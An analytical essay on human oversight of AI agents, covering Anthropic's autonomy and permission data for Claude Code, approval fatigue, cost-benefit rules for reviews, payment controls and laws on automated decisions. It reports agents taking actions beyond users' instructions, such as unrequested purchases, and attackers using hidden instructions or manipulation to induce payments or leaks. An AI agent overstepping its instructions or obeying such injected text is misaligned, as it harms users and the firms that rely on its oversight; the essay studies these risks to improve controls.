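Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One came from Claude Code, where the company could follow whole sessions. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other firms use to build their own agents on Claude. The company could see each call in context but couldn't link the calls into sessions. Privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude classify them.

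New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, which would be a move from human in the loop to human on the loop.

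The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. An agent that doesn't pause for approval can take many more actions in one turn, so a user who stops 9% of turns may be stopping a smaller share of actions than one who stops 5%. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the second was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. People who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who stayed even if nobody changed their habits.

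In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. For example, a record might contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), probably because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

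The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. If each task took 50 tool calls, and irreversible calls were spread evenly, about a third of tasks would include at least one. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test the result and restore an earlier version. The accounts assistant would have a much higher rate, since its main job is sending money. The sample also can't show which actions were only tests, or whether a person checked the work afterwards.

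### Standing permissions and disabled checks

In August 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people had configured Claude Code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version, which runs in a text window, had written at least one standing permission for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

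A standing permission can cover much more than its owner intended. A programmer tired of approving Python scripts can allow every command that starts with "python", but a Python script can delete files, send data to strangers or do almost anything else. Anthropic reports that 5% had allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, but does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with standing permissions. Depending on the answer, between about a quarter and a half of active users had in effect approved nearly everything in advance. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, such permissions demand less of the user's attention but silently widen what the agent may do.

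These figures show which settings were used but don't measure harm. Turning off checks may be reasonable in a sealed environment that contains nothing valuable, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the sessions ran in one. The company also published the figures to support its automated reviewer, which looks better compared with no checks at all.

However, an independent survey of 203 developers who use programming agents found similar habits (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers who checked the agent's code carefully were not reliably more careful about its actions.

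Lack of awareness doesn't seem to explain why developers skip close review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

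A better explanation is that supervision is the tiring part of the remaining work. In the same survey, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* likewise says that users choose to approve everything automatically because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

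### What they get in return

The prompts themselves can take little time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Those who approved all 18 actions spent 142 seconds doing so, or about eight seconds per action. Those with an automated reviewer that referred only ten actions to them spent 120 seconds.

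Waiting for approval is often a bigger problem, because an agent that asks for permission at 10 p.m. may do nothing more until morning. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. Anthropic says that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions with auto mode's automated reviewer as under the old default. Vorwerck wrote the piece for Anthropic about customers who were happy with the product, so it shows what is possible rather than what is typical.

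Anthropic also says that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. The company doesn't explain in the announcement how it made this comparison. Users chose whether to turn on auto mode, so the difference may exist because busy programmers, who had more prompts to avoid, were more likely to turn it on.

Suppose half of a company's programmers submit 12 changes a week and the other half submit 8. If four-fifths of the busier group turn on auto mode but only one-fifth of the others do, auto mode users will average 11.2 changes a week and everyone else 8.8. The users' average will be 27% higher even if auto mode has no effect on output.

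Busy programmers appear to adopt such tools sooner. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Those who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying GitHub's command-line agent than those who had created none. The study estimated that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have without the new tools. This suggests that agents can raise output, but the study compared using a command-line agent with not using one, so it didn't measure what removing the approval prompts adds. Field experiments that assigned AI tools to programmers at random have had mixed results, from no significant change in merged pull requests to a clear increase.

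More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produced. Some of the supervision that users avoid while the agent is working therefore has to be done afterwards, when somebody checks the result.

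### The change of default

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, people had to ask for it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that it was available only on Team plans and required an administrator's approval.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, as Hall's *PSA* (2026) confirmed that day. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and for those who used Claude through the API or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to evaluate it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan and provider, except for organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, according to Anthropic's user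 guide *permission modes*. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would make the same change the following week for Pro, Max and Team users.

Jeroen Vonk had already chosen to switch to auto mode in June. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) explains that the August change was different because a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

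Under the old default, a session could start with checks off only if the user had chosen that at launch or in a saved setting. Those choices override the new default, though Anthropic asks some users once whether they want to switch. The change therefore mostly affects people who had been approving actions by hand. If Anthropic's tests are a good guide, those who approved by reflex are probably safer now. But people who read each request have lost a check unless they see Claude Code's one-time notice and switch back, which takes a single key combination.

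Defaults also complicate the autonomy study. Anthropic acknowledges that the old default pushed new users towards approving each action, so some of their apparent caution may have been inertia. The same inertia will now keep people in auto mode. If surveys next year show that most users let a model review their agent's actions, that will be weak evidence that they trust the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. The developer's default determines that level for users who never open the settings.

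There is less evidence for the October change than for the August one. Anthropic says that its published safety data apply specifically to Claude Code. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and the autonomy study notes that this makes software unusually easy to supervise by watching and intervening. Someone who uses a Claude app for correspondence can't recall a message once it reaches a customer's inbox. The reviewer may do just as well with correspondence, but tests on programming tasks can't show that.

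### When a review is worth its cost

People who skip reviews aren't necessarily careless. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he weighs the time he saves against what the agent might get wrong and how catastrophic that would be. A simple rule expresses the same idea. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *h* the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of one review. On average, a review pays when

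*p* × *L* × *h* > *c*.

If the reviewer takes 20 seconds and her time costs $60 an hour, *c* is $0.33. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the review is worth its cost only if the expected loss per action (*p* × *L*) exceeds $2.45. At a 90% catch rate, the threshold is $0.37.

Many programming commands fall below both thresholds. If one command in 10,000 would do $1,000 of damage, the expected loss per command is $0.10. Reviewing 200 such commands would take over an hour and cost about $67, but even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $20 of expected loss. By contrast, a 20-second review of a $5,000 payment is worth its cost if more than about one such payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, even at the testers' catch rate.

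But a clerk is unlikely to reach a 90% catch rate in 20 seconds. If it takes her three minutes and a phone call, the review costs $3.00 and is worthwhile only when the expected loss exceeds $3.33. This longer review costs $2.67 more than the 20-second one and raises her catch rate by 76.4 percentage points, so it is the better choice when the expected loss exceeds about $3.49. She should therefore save careful checks for payments that are unusually large or unusually likely to be fraudulent.

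Reviewing requests that aren't worth the time may also make the clerk a little worse at reviewing the others. At the 5% catch rate of Anthropic's testers late in long sessions, the threshold for a 20-second review rises to $6.67.

The rule leaves out several things, and most of these omissions make skipping reviews look better than it is. Most importantly, the person who saves the time may not be the one who bears the loss. If an agent leaks a firm's customer records, the customers suffer much of the harm. A user who expects to bear a tenth of the loss will count only a tenth of *L*, so the quick review will seem worthwhile to her only when the total expected loss exceeds $24.50.

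The rule also treats *p* as fixed, but attackers can change it by responding to the rule. If the firm stops reviewing payments below £1,000 because fraud among them is rare, an attacker has good reason to send invoices for £950. The web page that presented agents with a $3 licence fee may have exploited such a gap. An attacker can also lower *h* by making a false invoice look routine. The firm's measurements of *p* and *h* may therefore be out of date within a year.

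Finally, the rule works with averages, and some losses are too large or too permanent to average out. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million has an expected cost of $100, but a small firm that the loss would bankrupt can't treat it as a $100 expense, because it would have no later transactions in which to make the money back. Other harms, such as the release of someone's medical records, have no convincing price. For losses like these, it makes more sense to prevent the action or require approval every time than to calculate an expected cost.

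Anthropic's autonomy study advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents and gains from fewer interruptions. Still, weighing friction against safety supports its advice for long runs of low-risk actions, but not for rare, costly or permanent ones.

### Grading the controls

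Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article had already divided their agents' work this way. Kunsman approves tool calls by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Duet, an assistant it began testing on 21 October. According to Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude*, Duet works on its own but asks before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes data.

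Yan's experiment suggests that ordinary users may not benefit much from setting permissions by type of action. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's instructions, compared with 60% for people who had reviewed every action from the start. Users had approved about nine in ten of the overreaching actions that went through.

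These actions included buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, which some participants may have been happy to accept, so the results don't measure failure to stop serious harm. A rule that requires an assistant to ask first only postpones the decision. If the accounts assistant had to ask before any payment, the clerk would have to review all 300 payments a week. The firm has to distinguish between payments, and it can do so in several ways.

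The company could require a clerk to approve payments above a set amount, such as £5,000. This rule is easy to program and focuses on large losses, but the timber merchant's £4,200 invoice would go through, and so would a large fraud divided into smaller invoices. The company could instead focus on the chance of fraud by requiring approval for payments to new suppliers, changed account numbers and amounts well outside a supplier's usual range. A criminal who takes over the merchant's mailbox still has to change the account number to get the money, so this rule would send his invoice to the clerk whatever its size. It would miss a dishonest supplier who bills the usual amount for timber that never arrives.

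If these rules together select ten payments a week, the clerk can spend much longer on each one and still finish sooner.

| Arrangement | Reviews a week | Time for each | Total time | Cost at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at every payment | 300 | 20 seconds | 100 minutes | $100 |
| Careful check of every payment | 300 | 3 minutes | 15 hours | $900 |
| Careful check of unusual payments | 10 | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | $30 |

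The third arrangement takes less than a third of the time of the first. It also stops more fraud if enough of the bad payments are among the ten. Suppose the clerk would catch 13.6% of bad payments with a quick look and 90% with a careful check. She would then catch more under the third arrangement if the selection rules sent her more than about 15% (13.6 ÷ 90) of the bad payments. If she were better at quick checks than Anthropic's testers and caught 45%, the rules would have to select more than half. Rules based on changed account numbers could well do that for diverted payments, but probably not for false deliveries.

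The gain comes from what she does in the three minutes, such as phoning a supplier. Fewer requests alone may not help much. In Yan's study, the automated reviewer referred every overreaching action to the user and cut requests from 18 to 10. People then spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of 8, but they blocked 54% of the overreaching actions, no more than people who were asked about every action. An 18-action session is too short to show much approval fatigue, so the result might be different over a full week of payments.

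The firm could also have her approve whole plans. On Monday the assistant would list the payments it planned to make that week, with each payee, account and amount. She could then notice problems she would miss in individual requests, such as two invoices for the same delivery. Claude Code already has a planning mode, in which the agent proposes changes and waits for approval before editing anything. But the first option on the approval screen also switches the session to auto mode, and the agent may then meet situations the plan didn't cover. Payments are easier to control because software can refuse any that differ from the approved list. Anything that arrives later in the week can wait for the next list or go to her separately.

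A spending cap requires none of her attention. If the assistant can pay out at most £20,000 a day, the firm can lose no more than that before the next morning, even if the assistant and every reviewer are fooled. Unlike approval by amount, a daily cap also limits the loss from a fraud split into small invoices. It doesn't make any particular payment less likely to be fraudulent, and a cap high enough for the firm's busiest day allows a large loss on an ordinary one. Separate caps for each supplier, based on its open orders, would be tighter but take more work to maintain.

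Delays reduce the loss by leaving time to cancel a payment. The firm could release payments to established accounts immediately but hold the first payment to a new account for two days. Meanwhile, it would email and phone the supplier using the old contact details, so the real supplier could object before the money left. The phone call could still reach the supplier if a criminal controlled the mailbox. When the change of bank is genuine, the delay adds almost no work for the clerk, but the supplier will be paid two days late unless the assistant starts early enough. The delay protects the firm only if the warning reaches someone who can recognise the fraud and cancel the payment in time.

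## What the law requires, and who answers for a decision

The law leaves the firm mostly free to choose among these controls for its payments to suppliers, and the Five Eyes agencies' guidance on approval steps is not binding. The law is stricter about decisions that seriously affect an individual, such as refusing her a loan or ending her work.

### Decisions that software may not make alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company can break it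 even if the person affected never invokes the right.

Software may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has given explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A lender that relies on either can therefore let its software refuse the applicant who missed payments while in hospital, provided that she can take her case to a person afterwards. Supporters of firm human control would want a person to approve such a decision first, but EU law often guarantees only an appeal.

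The article protects only individuals. If the accounts assistant delays a payment to a timber company, the company has no claim under it.

### When a score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from a credit agency. The agency can then say that the lender made the decision, and the lender can say that it only followed the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made the first argument against a woman known in court as OQ.

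A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase some she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection regulator in Hesse took no action, and OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

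The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of its reasoning, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

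This was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out, and it makes an employee's sign-off much less useful to a bank as a defence. But the Court did not say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Loan officers who almost never overrule the score may still examine every application carefully, so a court has to look at how they review applications.

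### Token involvement

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software used dozens of rules to flag suspicious behaviour. The company said that specialist staff then investigated each case, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the lower court accepted this explanation as proof of "meaningful human intervention".

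On 4 April 2023 the appeal court disagreed in the cases of three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown its staff's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* puts it. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked these drivers for their side. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before closing the account.

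Uber's process formally required two people to approve a decision, but both apparently started from the same software flag, and Uber could not show that they had added anything to it. An interview can produce facts the software lacked, such as a road closure that explains a suspicious detour. But it doesn't prove that the interviewer had an open mind, so the court's distinction is fairly generous to employers.

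In the linked rulings, which also involved the ride-hailing company Ola, the court required the companies to disclose the factors behind automated decisions and their approximate weights, and held that trade secrecy did not justify withholding everything. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply, which cost the company €584,000. But the right to this information covered only decisions made entirely by software. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), objected that people also need an explanation when an algorithm largely determines a decision that a person formally makes.

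Regulators have since imposed much larger penalties. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the original complaint, explains that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, without human intervention. Uber denies ever automating a permanent removal and plans to appeal. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The events took place between 2018 and 2022, so even if the fine survives the appeal, it came years too late to help drivers who lost their income.

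Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the prohibition. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change in an early draft. The Council agreed its position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted one. The present Article 22 stays in force until the Council and Parliament agree.

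### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 22 of the GDPR sets out when companies must involve a person in a decision, but it gives little detail on what that person needs to do the job. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers this for high-risk systems, which include software that assesses creditworthiness or helps employers hire, promote and dismiss people.

Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and it must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer, the organisation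 that uses the system, to carry out, or do both.

The people who oversee the system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. A loan officer would need to know that the application form has no field for a stay in hospital.
- Remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations to a person who then decides.
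- Interpret the output correctly. A 9.2% risk of default is an estimate based on similar applicants and doesn't mean that anyone has examined this applicant's circumstances.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt. This is the only part of Article 14 that comes close to firm human control, because the rest requires that people be able to intervene but not that they approve each decision.

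The duty on automation bias is weaker than it sounds, because staff can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false alert had been sure they would never do so. Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

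The Act covers manipulation separately in Article 15, which requires providers to make high-risk systems resilient to outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, for example through data poisoning or inputs designed to cause a mistake. Article 86 partly addresses Metikoš's objection by entitling people to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions, even if a person made the final decision.

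The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those for credit and employment, had moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* cites the amended Article 113 for both dates, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, includes them in its timetable. Neither date matters much to the accounts assistant, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying invoices.

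### Britain and California

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since February 2026. A company may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old prohibition still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

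The refused loan applicant has similar rights in Britain and the EU if the EU lender can rely on the contract exception. The British change matters more for decisions that EU law forbids because they fit none of its exceptions. The British law also defines a decision as solely automated when it involves no "meaningful human involvement", which addresses the kind of token review that the Amsterdam court rejected. When companies judge whether human involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a future government could make the test much stricter or looser without a new Act.

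California's legislature took a narrower approach with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, which covers only discipline and dismissal. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, says the bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system for either. If an employer relied primarily on the system, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that workers would get notices and access to data in these cases.

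The word "corroborate" is promising because it suggests that the reviewer needs evidence besides the system's own output. A manager who rereads the software's report before dismissing a warehouse worker has reviewed the decision but hardly corroborated it. But employers could try to avoid this duty by describing the system as one factor among many, and courts would then have to ask how much the system actually influenced the decision, as they did in the SCHUFA case.

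In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion. He complained that it would impose "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, according to HR Dive. The legislature passed SB 947 on 31 August 2026, giving him until 30 September to sign or veto it. A bill signed by then takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless it sets another date, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026).

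### The person who takes the blame

All of these laws assume that involving a person makes a decision more accountable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that it can make the decision less accountable. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, Elish says, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

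One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut, so they made the wrong decisions. Much of the blame fell on them, although other people had designed the misleading display.

In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software failed to recognise her correctly, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off when the computer was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, which is consistent with Elish's argument. But Uber had given one person the job of watching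 a car that mostly drove itself, and federal investigators criticised the company's poor supervision of its drivers as well as her inattention.

The accounts clerk is in a similar position. If she approves 300 payments a week after a quick look at each, the log will show her name beside the fraudulent one, but not that her manager refused to give her more time or that the screen left out the source of the account number. The firm may then discipline her without fixing either problem. An approval step can therefore make a firm less accountable, because without a clerk the firm would have had to explain how it had designed the process.

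This danger depends on how the company treats approvals. A clerk with the time, information and authority that firm human control requires controls the payment, and it is fair to ask her why she released it. Elish's argument is therefore an objection to naming someone as responsible without giving her all three.

### Rules that make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and found that the evidence suggests people can't do what most of these policies expect of them. Experiments on reviewers of AI agents tend to show the same. Worse, he argued, the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and nobody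 then has to show that the algorithm should be used at all.

Green would move the burden from the individual official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for a given decision, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

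For a benefits agency, this might mean testing whether caseworkers notice wrong recommendations, publishing the results, and abandoning the plan if caseworkers usually miss them. In the Dutch case against Uber, regulators took years to establish what human involvement had existed, which shows the value of asking early. Green's procedure would be slow, though, and an agency might keep a biased manual process while it waited for approval. The test could also go out of date as the software or the caseload changed.

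His proposal doesn't fully apply to private companies either, because no public body votes on a firm's accounting software. The part about evidence is easier to apply. A regulator or insurer could ask a firm how many planted false invoices its clerks catch, instead of asking only whether a clerk approves payments.

### Making the organisation answer

A refused applicant doesn't need to blame a particular employee if she can hold the lender to account. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, showed how simple it can be to hold a company to account. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

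Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal described this as treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

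The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer even though no employee had approved it. The ruling is a good reply to the claim that automation inevitably leaves a responsibility gap. It also avoids the moral crumple zone, because the company that chose the chatbot pays for the chatbot's mistakes. However, a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and having to pay C$812 doesn't give an airline much incentive to prevent such mistakes.

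Moffatt had also relied on the chatbot honestly and reasonably. The man who told a car dealer's chatbot to sell him a Tahoe for one dollar could hardly claim the same. A company can be responsible for its system's mistakes without having to honour promises that someone manipulates the system into making.

Compensation is also only part of accountability. The loan applicant may want someone to reconsider her application and give her reasons, and money doesn't replace either. The organisation can owe her these too, but it has to appoint a person to provide them.

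### When an attacker induces an approved payment

Suppose a criminal uses the timber merchant's mailbox to send a false notice of new bank details. The assistant and the clerk both accept it, and the firm loses £4,200. The criminal should pay it back, but the firm may never find him. The merchant has not been paid and can normally still demand its money.

The firm will probably bear the loss under English law. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank generally has to carry out a payment its customer has authorised, even if a fraudster deceived the customer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims of such fraud up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. These rules cover only consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff, so a firm with several hundred suppliers is probably too large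 to qualify.

The clerk's approval makes it hard for the firm to argue that the payment was unauthorised. The firm might have no stronger argument without her approval, because it gave the assistant the power to make payments, but courts have barely begun to consider payments by AI agents. The firm could try to recover the money from the assistant's developer, though software contracts often limit such claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes developers liable for defective software sold after 9 December 2026, and poor security can count as a defect. But the Directive compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, not businesses for misdirected payments.

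A firm is not automatically excused because an outsider's attack exposed personal data. A week after the SCHUFA judgment, the same court ruled on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that when criminals steal personal data from an organisation, the organisation can avoid paying compensation only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the damage. The same reasoning would apply if a hidden instruction caused the assistant to email customers' records to a stranger.

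Where the law leaves a choice, the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. For a changed account number, this is usually the firm, because a phone call to the merchant costs a few pounds and the developer can't make it. If the firm could pass the loss to the clerk, it would have less reason to give her time for the call. She should bear the loss only if she was dishonest or recklessly ignored a check she had the means to carry out. For most mistakes, her employer's ordinary disciplinary rules are enough.

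The developer is better placed to fix weaknesses that all its customers share. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms use the same assistant and suffer a total of 260 successful attacks a year. At £4,200 per attack, they lose about £1.09 million. A repair that cost £200,000 and stopped half of the attacks would save them about £546,000 in the first year. But the average firm loses only £1,092 a year, so it would never pay for the repair alone. If the developer bears none of the loss, its main reason to make the repair is the fear of losing customers.

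A reasonable rule would make the firm pay first, then let it recover from the developer if the attack exploited a weakness that the developer knew about and could have fixed at reasonable cost. The firm might recover when an email contains text that imitates a second email from a trusted sender, since researchers have already reported that weakness to the vendors. It could not recover from the developer for a convincing notice sent from the merchant's real mailbox, because no repair to the assistant would reveal that the sender was a criminal. The merchant might then owe the firm a contribution if it had protected its mailbox carelessly, and the bank that opened the criminal's account might owe one too.

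The drawback of such a rule is that proving what happened could easily cost more than £4,200. The firm would need a record of what the assistant had read, where the account number came from and what the clerk saw when she approved the payment. Developers could design the product to keep that record, but they have little reason to do so unless customers or the law require it, because they would expect to pay when the record showed a fault.
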